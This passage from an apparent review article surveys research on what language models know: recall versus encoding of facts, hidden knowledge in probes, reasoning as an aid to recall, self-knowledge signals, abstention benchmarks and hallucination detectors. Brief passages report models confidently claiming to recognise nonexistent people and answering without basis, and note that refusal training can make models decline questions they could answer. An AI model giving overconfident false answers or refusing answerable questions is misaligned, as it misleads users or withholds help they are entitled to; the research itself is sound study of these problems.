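Aijaz and colleagues give two reasons to think that the unknown facts are missing from the models. For 91% to 98% of these facts, the correct answer appeared in none of the eight attempts, and the probe could recognise the facts as unknown. Neither reason rules out recall failures. A stored answer may be too improbable to appear in eight attempts, or even in 1,000, as Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) report in *Inside-Out*. Aijaz and colleagues also trained the probe on whether the model answers correctly, so it could flag as unknown a fact that the model had stored but couldn't recall. They concede that they can't fully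 separate missing facts from recall failures, and add that the gap is real for practical purposes either way.

### Where the disagreement comes from

The studies used very different facts. Calderon and colleagues looked for facts that were probably in models' training data, and discarded any for which a model with web search found several answers or asked for clarification. Aijaz and colleagues chose a subject because they expected models to cover it poorly.

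Both studies tested Gemma models, so their results can be roughly compared. Without thinking, Gemma 3 27B recalled 37% of the facts in the first study. The newer and slightly larger Gemma 4 31B recalled only 17% of those in the second, even with questions in English. The second study required correct answers to one question per fact instead of four, but required more consistency. The choice of facts therefore probably accounts for much of the difference.

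The choice of models also matters. The first study found near-complete encoding in a few leading commercial models, none of which Aijaz and colleagues tested. Gemma 3 12B, which is closer in size to the models they did test, left more than a third of the first study's facts unencoded.

A test with bare questions can't show whether a model failed to encode a fact or encoded it but couldn't recall it. In the first study, Gemma 3 27B did not directly know 64% of the facts, but it had encoded 63% of those. The second study's method would have labeled many of them unknown. Weaker models had encoded fewer of the facts they did not directly know, with 53% for Gemma 3 12B and 14% for Gemma 3 1B. If the encoded share is also smaller for rarer facts, most failures in the second study could be encoding failures, but its data don't show this directly.

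An experiment could test whether obscure facts are missing from a model or just hard to reach. Aijaz and colleagues stored the Wikipedia sentence that supports each answer, so researchers could give their models the text leading up to the answer and count how many unknown facts the models complete.

### Whether a completion proves storage

Such a test would also need to measure guessing. The passage about Love and Money doesn't mention Paterson, but it gives the band's city, its year of formation and the names of his colleagues, any of which could help a model narrow down the answer. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that are easy to guess, but they relied on another language model to identify them. They do not report how often models complete passages about facts the models could not have learned, such as events after their training. Gemma 3 1B completed only 14% of the facts,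 so the passages don't simply give the answers away, but a larger model is probably better at both guessing and remembering.

A completion also doesn't show where the model learned something. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found 50-token sequences that a model could complete when given the first half. When they removed exact copies of these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, it still completed about 40% of them. When they also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Many of the remaining completions came from near-duplicates, and others followed predictable patterns such as counting.

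This is less of a problem for the encoding test, because a model that learned about Paterson from another page has still stored the fact. His name also isn't a pattern that a model could continue by counting.

A hint much shorter than a passage can be enough for a model to answer correctly. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. But they point out that someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess "Paris" without knowing the fact.

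In four of the models, they therefore compared the correct first token with an incorrect one that suited the same type of answer and that the model had given about the same probability. They used only questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely candidates. Either token usually changed the model's answer, so false hints were often followed too. But the models continued the correct token more confidently than the incorrect one in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

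If a model recognises the correct start in a share *r* of cases and otherwise favours one at random, then

share favouring the correct start = *r* + (1 − *r*)/2

A result of 60% gives *r* = 20%, and 67% gives about 33%. The models thus seem to have held some relevant information for a fifth to a third of these difficult questions. Correct completions after a hint are reasonable evidence of storage when measured across many facts, but a single correct completion is weak evidence that the model had stored that particular fact.

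### Recognition without recall

Some models can identify an answer they can't produce. When models had to supply the answer, 12 of the 13 that Calderon and colleagues tested did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5, for instance, recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the direct form and 74% in the reverse form. When the researchers offered four options instead, nine models did better on the reverse questions and the other four did about equally well on both. This suggests that models store the link between Paterson and his band in a form they can use in both directions, but have trouble recalling the band's name when given his.

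However, the options may have made some reverse questions easier. In the published example, the question asks which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the wrong options is "Friends Again", which the question practically rules out.

Gekhman and colleagues study recognition with a definition that doesn't depend on a single answer. They collect many candidate answers to a question, score each one, and calculate

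knowledge = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

Scores from the model's output probabilities give an external measure of the knowledge it expresses, while scores from a probe on its hidden states give an internal measure of the knowledge it holds. The model has hidden knowledge if the internal measure is higher than every external measure tested.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B had to name the company that produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same designation, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.012. Pairing each of the two correct candidate answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The output probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of them, and the probe did so in all eight.

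The full study covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question. On average, the probe measured 40% more knowledge than the best external method, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. That external method was to show the model an answer and read the probability that it would call the answer true. This worked better than using the probability of generating the answer, so even the models' ordinary outputs showed that they could recognize some correct answers they failed to recall.

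For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate in some of these cases, which made up 9% of all questions. They describe this as perfect knowledge of an answer that the model practically never produces.

Some of these cases could also be explained by a probe that scores familiar names higher. The added answer is always a real person or company, while a model's wrong answers may include invented names. Such a probe would then rank the correct answer first even if the model had no stored link between it and the question. Comparing the correct spouse with the real spouses of other people would test this.

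Hidden knowledge is hard to use. The models were right 21.2% of the time on average when they answered in the usual way, and 23.7% when the probe chose from the 1,000 samples. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates, but adding the correct answer requires knowing it beforehand.

### Thinking as an aid to recall

Reasoning before answering helps a model with mathematics because it can break a problem into steps. It is less obvious why reasoning should help a model recall a single fact, such as a bassist's name. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues studied this in *Thinking to Recall* (2026), using three models whose reasoning they could switch on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B. They used 1,000 difficult factual questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 template questions from EntityQuestions.

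Researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured how often at least one was correct. Reasoning raised this rate for every model on both question sets, and nearly doubled it in some cases. Questions labeled as needing several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, so breaking down the question can't be the main reason for the improvement.

Success within 100 attempts is weak evidence that a model has stored an answer. In one of the researchers' examples, the question is what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Random guesses among 30 plausible years would include the correct one within 100 attempts 97% of the time. The gains on a single attempt are more convincing, and the researchers traced them to two mechanisms in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

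The first is extra computation. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Ordinary reasoning reached 27.9% and 56.9%, so filler gave most of the benefit. Some of that benefit may come from the reasoning mode itself, but a single "Let me think." helped less than the repeated version. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit increased until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

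The second mechanism, which Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming, is that the model recalls related facts that make the answer easier to reach. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini answered "Jitari Malla" without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. Gemini named Birendra when given the list of the other kings, but not when given filler of similar length. Across both datasets, the extracted facts also helped much more than filler.

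Models can recall false facts while reasoning, which makes a wrong final answer more likely. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when every checked fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers. But even among attempts at the same question, those with false facts were correct less often.

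Models don't necessarily reason in the way that best helps recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia and found that explicitly telling them to think step by step could still improve their answers. They also report that reinforcement learning can teach models to recall facts better.

Calderon and colleagues found that thinking mainly helps with facts that a model has encoded. In models trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they could not recall without thinking, but less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. It helped Gemini 3 Pro more with rare facts (20 points) than with popular ones (11 points), and it reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions from 9 points to 2. These models also gave correct answers more consistently when thinking, so they weren't just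 producing a wider range of guesses. Gemma 3, which was prompted to reason but not trained to, became less consistent, and its 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions recovered only about a fifth of the encoded facts they had missed.

Facts that pass the encoding test are probably easier in other ways too, so comparing them with unencoded facts can't isolate the effect of encoding. The comparison still helps to interpret the small gains that Aijaz and colleagues found. Thinking raised the share of facts that Gemma 4 12B knew from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. Switching gpt-oss-120B from low to high reasoning effort raised its Arabic share from 11.5% to 16.1% but used about 20 times as many tokens. In English, high effort did no better than medium, although many of the high-effort attempts ran out of space before reaching an answer. Gemma and gpt-oss also reasoned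 about twice as long on unknown facts as on known ones, and this longer reasoning nearly always ended in a wrong answer.

These gains allow a rough estimate of how many facts Gemma 4 12B had stored but missed without thinking. Thinking added 2.5 points in Arabic. If it recovered 40% to 65% of these facts, they would make up 4% to 6% of the collection. At Gemma 3's lower recovery rate, they would make up about 13%. The true share could be higher if these facts are unusually hard to recover. But without thinking, Gemma 4 12B did not know 93.5% of the collection, so by this estimate, the model had not stored most of the facts it missed.

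## Whether models know the limits of their knowledge

A gap in a model's knowledge does less harm if something reveals it. Researchers have looked for such a warning in four places and have described all four as a model knowing what it knows.

| What they measure | How they test it |
|---|---|
| A signal before the answer | A probe on the hidden states of the question predicts whether the answer will be right |
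| A signal after the answer | A probe on the hidden states of the answer predicts whether it is right |
| What the model says when asked | Researchers ask the model whether it can answer, or whether a given answer is true |
| Abstention | Researchers count how often the model declines, and on which questions |

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. The Polish models in Brzezinka's study carried a nearly perfect signal of whether a name was famous or invented, but they almost never declined to answer.

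### Asking a model whether its answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) shaped much of the later work with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They studied Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. In one test, they sampled an answer from a model, then showed the model the question and that answer and asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) is their name for the probability that the model assigns to "(A)".

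P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in larger models. Answers to which the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be correct than its average answer. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, at least for short answers. A model that sees "Thomas Jefferson" twice and "James Monroe" once has more evidence for judging an answer than one that sees only "James Monroe".

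As with a probe, P(True) can rank answers well and still misclassify them if the cut-off is in the wrong place. If a model gives every right answer a P(True) of 0.58 and every wrong one 0.52, the ranking is perfect, but a cut-off of 0.5 labels them all true. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) tended to sit near 0.5 when the prompt contained no worked examples. Adding examples mainly improved calibration (whether, for instance, about 70% of the answers with a P(True) of 0.7 are correct) and improved the ranking less.

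Training a model to be a helpful assistant can also distort its confidence. On multiple-choice questions, Anthropic's assistant models looked badly calibrated, but dividing their raw scores by 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. For example, if one of two options leads by 5 points, its probability is 99.3%. The division reduces the lead to 2 points and the probability to 88%. The order of the options stays the same, so the models' confidence was exaggerated but still informative.

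Asking models directly whether they can answer a question has worked less well. When Ji and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B whether it could answer a query accurately, it was overconfident and usually predicted that it could. Giving it examples hardly helped. A classifier using the same model's hidden states predicted hallucinations in question answering with 83% accuracy. Newer models are also overconfident to some degree, since Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise some people who don't exist.

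### Training a model to predict its own success

P(True) concerns a particular answer. Kadavath and colleagues also wanted a model to judge a question before answering it, and they call the result P(IK), for "I know". They had each model answer every training question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they added 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 with the label "I don't know". They then attached a small output layer to the model and trained it, along with the rest of the model, to predict the labels. P(IK) is therefore an estimate of this share:

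P(IK) ≈ correct samples / all samples

Unlike an ordinary probe, this method changes the model's parameters. It shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, but not that the original model already contained the prediction in a readable form. A model can also succeed without knowing the answer. For example, a model that picks a number at random from 1 to 100 will usually succeed when asked for a composite number in that range, because 74 of the 100 numbers are composite.

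The table shows results for the 52-billion-parameter model. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Always predicting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
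| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

The first four tasks in the table were used for training, so the maths problems were new to both versions. A model that had learned P(IK) from trivia ranked arithmetic problems very well but was poorly calibrated on them. On story completion, it gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its Brier score was much worse than that of a constant guess. The sense of its own abilities that the model learned from trivia therefore only partly generalized to other tasks.

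P(IK) also responds to information in the prompt. The model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. This rose to 78% when Kadavath and colleagues put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although they had trained P(IK) only on questions without added context. This is sensible, but it means P(IK) measures whether the model can get the answer from any source, including the prompt.

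### Reading the signal before the answer

A model's hidden states for a subject's name alone can indicate how much the model knows about that subject. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, gave models the text "This document describes" followed by a name, such as George Washington. They averaged the hidden states at the last token of the name over three layers, about three-quarters of the way through the model. From this average, a simple probe predicted the share of questions about the subject that the model would answer correctly.

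They tested this on subjects from PopQA, with about five questions per subject. The probe's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, depending on the model, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for Wikipedia page views. Squaring these correlations shows that the probe accounts for 34% to 46% of the variation in accuracy, and page views for 6% to 10%. The true relationship may be stronger, because five questions give only a rough measure of what a model knows about a subject.

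The probe's score was also lower for subjects on which models hedged more often, so the hidden states and the models' behaviour agree to some extent. But the score did not always change with accuracy when a model was trained further. Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time. Accuracy on that subject rose by 0.16 on average, and the probe's score by 0.18. Accuracy on other subjects fell, as often happens when a model learns something new, but their scores hardly changed.

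For 85 of those other subjects, accuracy had dropped from 0.50 to 0.24. When the researchers copied the subject's hidden states from a middle layer to the second-to-last one, skipping the layers between, accuracy returned almost to its original level. The model still held the information but had stopped producing it, so a probe of this kind, which detects stored information, can overestimate how well a model will answer.

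The probe also can't distinguish between facts about the same subject. As Gottesman and Geva point out, you can't tell from a score of 55% for Napoleon whether the model knows which military academy he attended. The probe may also rely partly on the kind of subject. In a version based on words decoded from the hidden states, "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" were among the words that raised the predicted accuracy. If a model is good at questions about films, the probe can make a decent prediction just by recognising that the subject is a film.

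In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one probe per layer at the last token before the answer, where the model has processed the whole question, and averaged the probes' raw scores. On TruthfulQA, this average predicted errors in the model's own answer with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.81 across six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Their results of up to 0.99 on other benchmarks came from a different task, judging statements already in the prompt.

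This method beat a detector that scored the finished answer, but mostly because the detector was weak. It reached only 0.52 to 0.61, even though seeing the finished answer can only add information. More importantly, Guo and colleagues didn't compare their method with one that used only the text of the question, so the results don't show how much of the signal depends on the model's own knowledge.

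### How much the question gives away

Seo and colleagues measured how well a classifier with no access to Llama 3 8B could predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly. They trained the classifier on vectors from sentence-BERT, a text-embedding model that represents a question's meaning as a vector. Sentence-BERT has 22.7 million parameters, about 350 times fewer than Llama 3 8B, and holds very little factual knowledge.

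On ParaRel, this classifier, which never examined Llama, had an AUROC of 0.826, while a probe on Llama's own hidden states reached 0.888. By this comparison, only the difference of about 0.06 is evidence of self-knowledge.

One reason is that ParaRel marks some correct answers wrong. Daniel Bernoulli was both a physicist and a mathematician, but when the question is what field he worked in, ParaRel accepts only "physics" and counts "mathematics" as an error. The classifier can then score well by learning that answers to questions about fields of work often count as errors, which has nothing to do with Llama's knowledge.

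Seo and colleagues then made such shortcuts harder to use by removing some types of question, such as those with two options, or by testing the classifiers on subject areas absent from their training data. The last column below shows the difference as a share of the distance between the embedding model's score and a perfect 1.0.

| Questions | Embedding model | Probe on Llama 3 8B | Difference | Share of remaining distance |
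|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 | 35% |
| ParaRel, new subject areas | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 | 30% |
| HotpotQA, original | 0.684 | 0.806 | 0.122 | 39% |
| HotpotQA, without two-option questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 | 40% |
| Mintaka, original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 | 31% |
| Mintaka, fewer types and new subject areas | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 | 29% |
| Explain (long answers), original | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 | 50% |
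| Explain, new subject areas | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 | 17% |

(The differences come from unrounded scores. The paper lists 0.085 for the original Mintaka questions, and elsewhere gives 0.701 as the embedding model's score on HotpotQA.)

Both predictors did worse in every controlled version, which supports the claim that shortcuts inflated the original scores. But when a classifier is tested on new subject areas, it may lose a genuine signal along with the shortcut, which could explain some of the drop.

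On ParaRel, the estimated self-knowledge doubled when Seo and colleagues controlled for subject area. They suggest that the probe relies more on information about the model when the question reveals less. The last column supports a simpler explanation, which is that the embedding model already scored 0.826 and left the probe little room to improve on it. As a share of that room, the probe's advantage was about the same before and after the control, as it was on HotpotQA and Mintaka.

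This is one way the assumption that the two contributions add can fail, and overlap between them is another. If Llama knows a lot about science, "this is a science question" and "recall is strong" will often be true of the same question. The subtraction attributes everything they share to the question, so it measures only what the model's state adds and could underestimate how much the state contains. It could also overestimate this, because an embedding model this small may miss aspects of the question that Llama picks up, and the subtraction then counts those as self-knowledge.

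The model's output probabilities transferred to new subject areas better than its hidden states did. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and used the probabilities of its most likely first tokens as a confidence score. On ParaRel's original questions, this score had an AUROC of 0.69, far below that of the hidden-state probe. On new subject areas, the score reached 0.73 and the probe 0.70, and combining the two gave 0.76.

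### Comparing a model with its peers

Another language model is a stronger baseline than a small embedding model because it understands the question about as well as the model under test. In an earlier experiment by Ji and colleagues, a classifier using Mistral 7B's hidden states predicted Llama 2 7B's hallucinations in question answering with 81.0% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for one using Llama's own.

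In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) argue that such results may hide self-knowledge. On about 80% of factual questions, two similar models are either both right or both wrong. If Gemma's hidden states predict whether Gemma will answer correctly, they will therefore usually predict whether Llama will too. So Ashuach and colleagues trained probes on all questions but tested them on those where one model was right and the other wrong. The table gives the AUROC of a model's own probe minus that of the best probe on another model, for TriviaQA.

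| Model | All questions | Questions where the models differ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 |

The models' own probes had a small but statistically significant advantage on the questions where the models differ. For factual questions, the advantage appeared from about layer 10 to 15 onwards, which fits the idea that it comes from recall. The advantage did not appear in mathematics, perhaps because the difficulty of a maths problem depends more on the problem than on what a particular model remembers.

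Despite this advantage, a probe with access to one of two similar models can hardly predict which of them will be right. Ashuach and colleagues also report the advantage as a share of the distance to a perfect score, and the two figures together give the AUROC. For a model's own probe on these TriviaQA questions, it was only about 0.48 to 0.57 averaged over layers, and 0.53 to 0.61 at the best layer.

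Some of the advantage may also come from systematic errors in the other model's probe. On these questions, Llama fails whenever Gemma succeeds, so a probe on Gemma that partly detects Gemma's own success will tend to be wrong about Llama. But this can happen only if Gemma's hidden states contain information specific to Gemma, so the result is still evidence for some self-knowledge.

Kadavath and colleagues found a similarly small effect in 2022. They trained two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, to estimate P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. The two models had learned from different text. A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on trivia questions that only A answered correctly and 0.41 on those that only B answered correctly. B's average was 0.48 on the questions that only B answered correctly and 0.41 on those that only A did.

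The high-scoring probes that Aijaz and colleagues trained on unknown facts may be a good practical guide to where a model fails. But the models in that study largely failed on the same facts, so much of the boundary between known and unknown facts is common to many models and could be predictable from the question. A high AUROC is therefore not enough to show that hidden states encode one model's own boundary. A probe trained on those states would also have to outperform predictions from the question's text and from another model's hidden states, and so far the margin is a few points. The features for unknown names in Gemma 2 are better evidence in one respect, because changing them changed the model's behavior.

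### Judging an answer after it exists

Once a model has written its answer, a probe can judge the answer as well as the question. Kadavath and colleagues note that this is a different kind of problem. Whether a model will name "Lazar Ristovski" as a film's director is a question about the model, but someone who knows the film could judge whether that answer is right without knowing anything about the model. Aiersilan's probes likewise separated true from false answers that the model had not written.

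A detector can score well mostly by tracking how difficult the questions are. For example, a detector might rate every answer to an easy question 0.9 and every answer to a hard one 0.2. Suppose the model answers one question of each kind ten times, and gets nine right on the easy one and one right on the hard one. Across the 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the detector's AUROC is 0.90 (counting ties as half), even though it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

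*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) therefore reports a second score that compares only answers to the same question. The imaginary detector would get 0.5. The paper's detector summarises the hidden states of all answer tokens in nine middle layers. These are its results on TruthfulQA, along with those of HARP, an earlier detector.

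| Detector and model | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, same question |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Sharma and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| HARP, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| HARP, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.68 |

A score of 0.82 for answers to the same question is strong evidence that the signal after the answer reflects more than the question's difficulty. It supports a signal about the particular answer better than any evidence from before the answer does. The hidden states may still reflect visible features such as the answer's length or phrasing, and another model that read the same answers might do just as well. Orgad and colleagues also found that the signal transfers poorly between tasks, and errors that come from a strong association remain hard to catch.

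### Declining to answer

Abstention is the only one of the four that directly protects a user who sees just the model's replies. Whether a benchmark encourages it depends on the scoring. Under plain accuracy, "I don't know" counts the same as a wrong answer, so a model should always guess. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, introduced a benchmark called AA-Omniscience that treats the two differently. It gives a point for a correct answer, takes one away for a wrong answer, and gives nothing for declining:

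net score = percentage correct − percentage wrong

If a model has a chance *p* of being right, an answer is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average. Answering pays only if *p* is above 50%. SimpleQA Verified is more lenient towards guessing. Its main score, F1, combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly:

F1 = 2 × correct / (all questions + attempted questions)

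Another guess raises this score on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 0.4 would therefore gain from guesses with only a 25% chance of being right, whereas AA-Omniscience would penalise them.

Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. This rate is easy to misread. For example, the hypothetical models below are each asked 100 questions and could answer 60 correctly.

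| Behaviour | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| Declines half the questions at random | 30 | 20 | 50 | 10 | 29% |
| Declines 30 of the 40 it would get wrong | 60 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 25% |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

A model that declines questions at random needs no self-knowledge, but it lowers its hallucination rate almost as much as a model that declines the questions it would get wrong. Only the net score distinguishes these two behaviors. In one ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, probably because it declined nearly everything.

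Net scores have risen quickly. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored above zero in an early ranking, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. A model that declined every question would have done at least as well as the other 36. In the later ranking that included MiniCPM5-1B, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43.

Much of this progress came from models knowing more. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the score of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, to its accuracy rather than a low rate of hallucination. Its successor, Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 43, which implies that it answered about 24% wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 9%. When Fable 5.1 did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about three times out of four.

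On a newer version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%. (Fable could pass some questions to another model in these runs, as Fable 5 did with 9% of them, so the score may not reflect a single model's memory.) Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, so each must have answered at most 4% of all the questions wrongly. Current frontier models can abstain when they lack an answer, and the most accurate model is not the one with the fewest wrong answers.

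A model could give few wrong answers because it can identify the questions it would get wrong or because it is cautious in general. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by making the model answer the questions it had declined. If nearly all of those answers are wrong, the model declined the right questions, but if many are correct, its caution also led it to withhold correct answers.

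Training probably determines much of this behaviour. A post on the forum LessWrong, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, suggests that models form an internal signal for unanswerable questions when they first learn from text, and that later training on human feedback teaches them to give any answer rather than none. This would explain why some models answer despite having the signal, though the post acknowledges that the signal may represent something else, such as how plausible a question sounds. The results for Gemini 4 suggest that developers can train models to abstain instead, but they don't show whether the model then relies on the signals that probes detect.

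## Using the signals: detection, abstention and lookup

A truthfulness signal makes answers more reliable only if something acts on it. If a model names Sachin Kundalkar as the director of *The White Suit* and a detector flags the name as doubtful, the system can withhold the name or search for the right one. Developers can also train the model to say "I don't know".

### Two detectors that use the predicted route

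Luo and colleagues built two detectors on their distinction between question-anchored and answer-anchored signals. Both use the probe that predicts an answer's route.

The first is a mixture of two specialised probes. They trained one on question-anchored answers and the other on answer-anchored answers, and combined the results:

p(hallucination) = π × p(question probe) + (1 − π) × p(answer probe)

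π is the predicted probability that the answer is question-anchored. Suppose π is 0.8 for the answer "Columbia", the question probe gives a 10% chance of hallucination, and the answer probe gives 60%. The mixture is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20. If π were 0.3, the same two estimates would give 0.03 + 0.42 = 0.45.

The second detector, pathway reweighting, changes the hidden state before a probe reads it. It rescales the attention from the exact answer tokens to the exact question tokens:

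new attention = [1 + π*α*(question) − (1 − π)*α*(answer)] × old attention

The two *α* values are positive numbers learned for each attention head. If they are 0.5 and 0.4, a π of 0.9 multiplies the attention by 1.41, and a π of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.69. The hidden state therefore contains more information from the question when the signal is likely to come from there. The model's answer doesn't change, because the rescaling applies only during detection.

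The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3 8B, including two tests of what makes the mixture work.

| Detector | PopQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain probe | 0.887 | 0.702 |
| Mixture, route chosen at random | 0.755 | 0.666 |
| Mixture of two ordinary probes | 0.891 | 0.712 |
| Mixture of specialised probes | 0.921 | 0.746 |
| Pathway reweighting | 0.940 | 0.791 |

Specialised probes do worse than one ordinary probe when answers are routed to them at random, so each depends on getting the right kind of answer. Two ordinary probes hardly improve on one, so the gain doesn't come just from combining probes.

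The mixture is also a more flexible classifier, though. A logistic regression separates right from wrong answers with one flat boundary, while combining two with a variable weight can produce a curved one. A small neural network, or a mixture whose probes specialise in popular and obscure subjects, might do as well without reference to routes. Luo and colleagues did not report comparing their mixture with either.

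Reweighting has a similar problem, because it trains the *α* values together with the probe. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so reweighting can train as many as 2,048 more numbers than the plain probe does. Without a test that trains the same numbers but ignores the predicted route, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the route. The gains were also smaller for Llama 3 70B, where reweighting raised the AUROC from 0.869 to 0.901 on PopQA and from 0.744 to 0.782 on Natural Questions.

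Both detectors need a knockout run for every training answer to label its route. Reweighting also needs the exact question and answer tokens for every new answer. Luo and colleagues drew their training and test questions from the same datasets, and probes often transfer poorly between tasks, so the improvement might not carry over to other kinds of question.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

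When a detector is used, the decision to abstain is made outside the model. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced an early method for training the model to make that decision itself. They had a model answer each training question once and compared its answer with the correct one. They then trained it on the correct answers, followed by "I am sure" if it had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. In a variant, they replaced the answers to questions it had got wrong with an expression of uncertainty.

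The R-Tuning paper scored models by average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are correct. On ParaRel questions from new subject areas, LLaMA 13B scored 77 after R-Tuning and 64 after ordinary fine-tuning, but LLaMA 7B scored lower after R-Tuning, at 75 compared with 78.

One weakness of this training is that it judges what a model knows from a single attempt. If a model gets a question right half the time, chance decides whether the training teaches it to be sure or unsure. *KARL* (2026) argues that supervised methods of this kind lead models to memorise refusal patterns, so they refuse questions they could answer and generalise poorly to new areas. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that such training can also leave a model too willing to answer, and builds its training data from the model's internal beliefs instead.

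### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

Ordinary fine-tuning presents a different risk. If the training examples contain facts the model doesn't know, it might learn to give answers it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked the model each question 170 times and called a fact unknown if it never gave the correct answer. Then they fine-tuned it on datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

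The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Unknown facts did little harm if training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, because the model had learned few of them by then. They did considerable harm if training continued until the model had learned every example. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the best-known test questions correctly at the early stopping point, but 55.8% at the end. Across all the training sets, a simple formula accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

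accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

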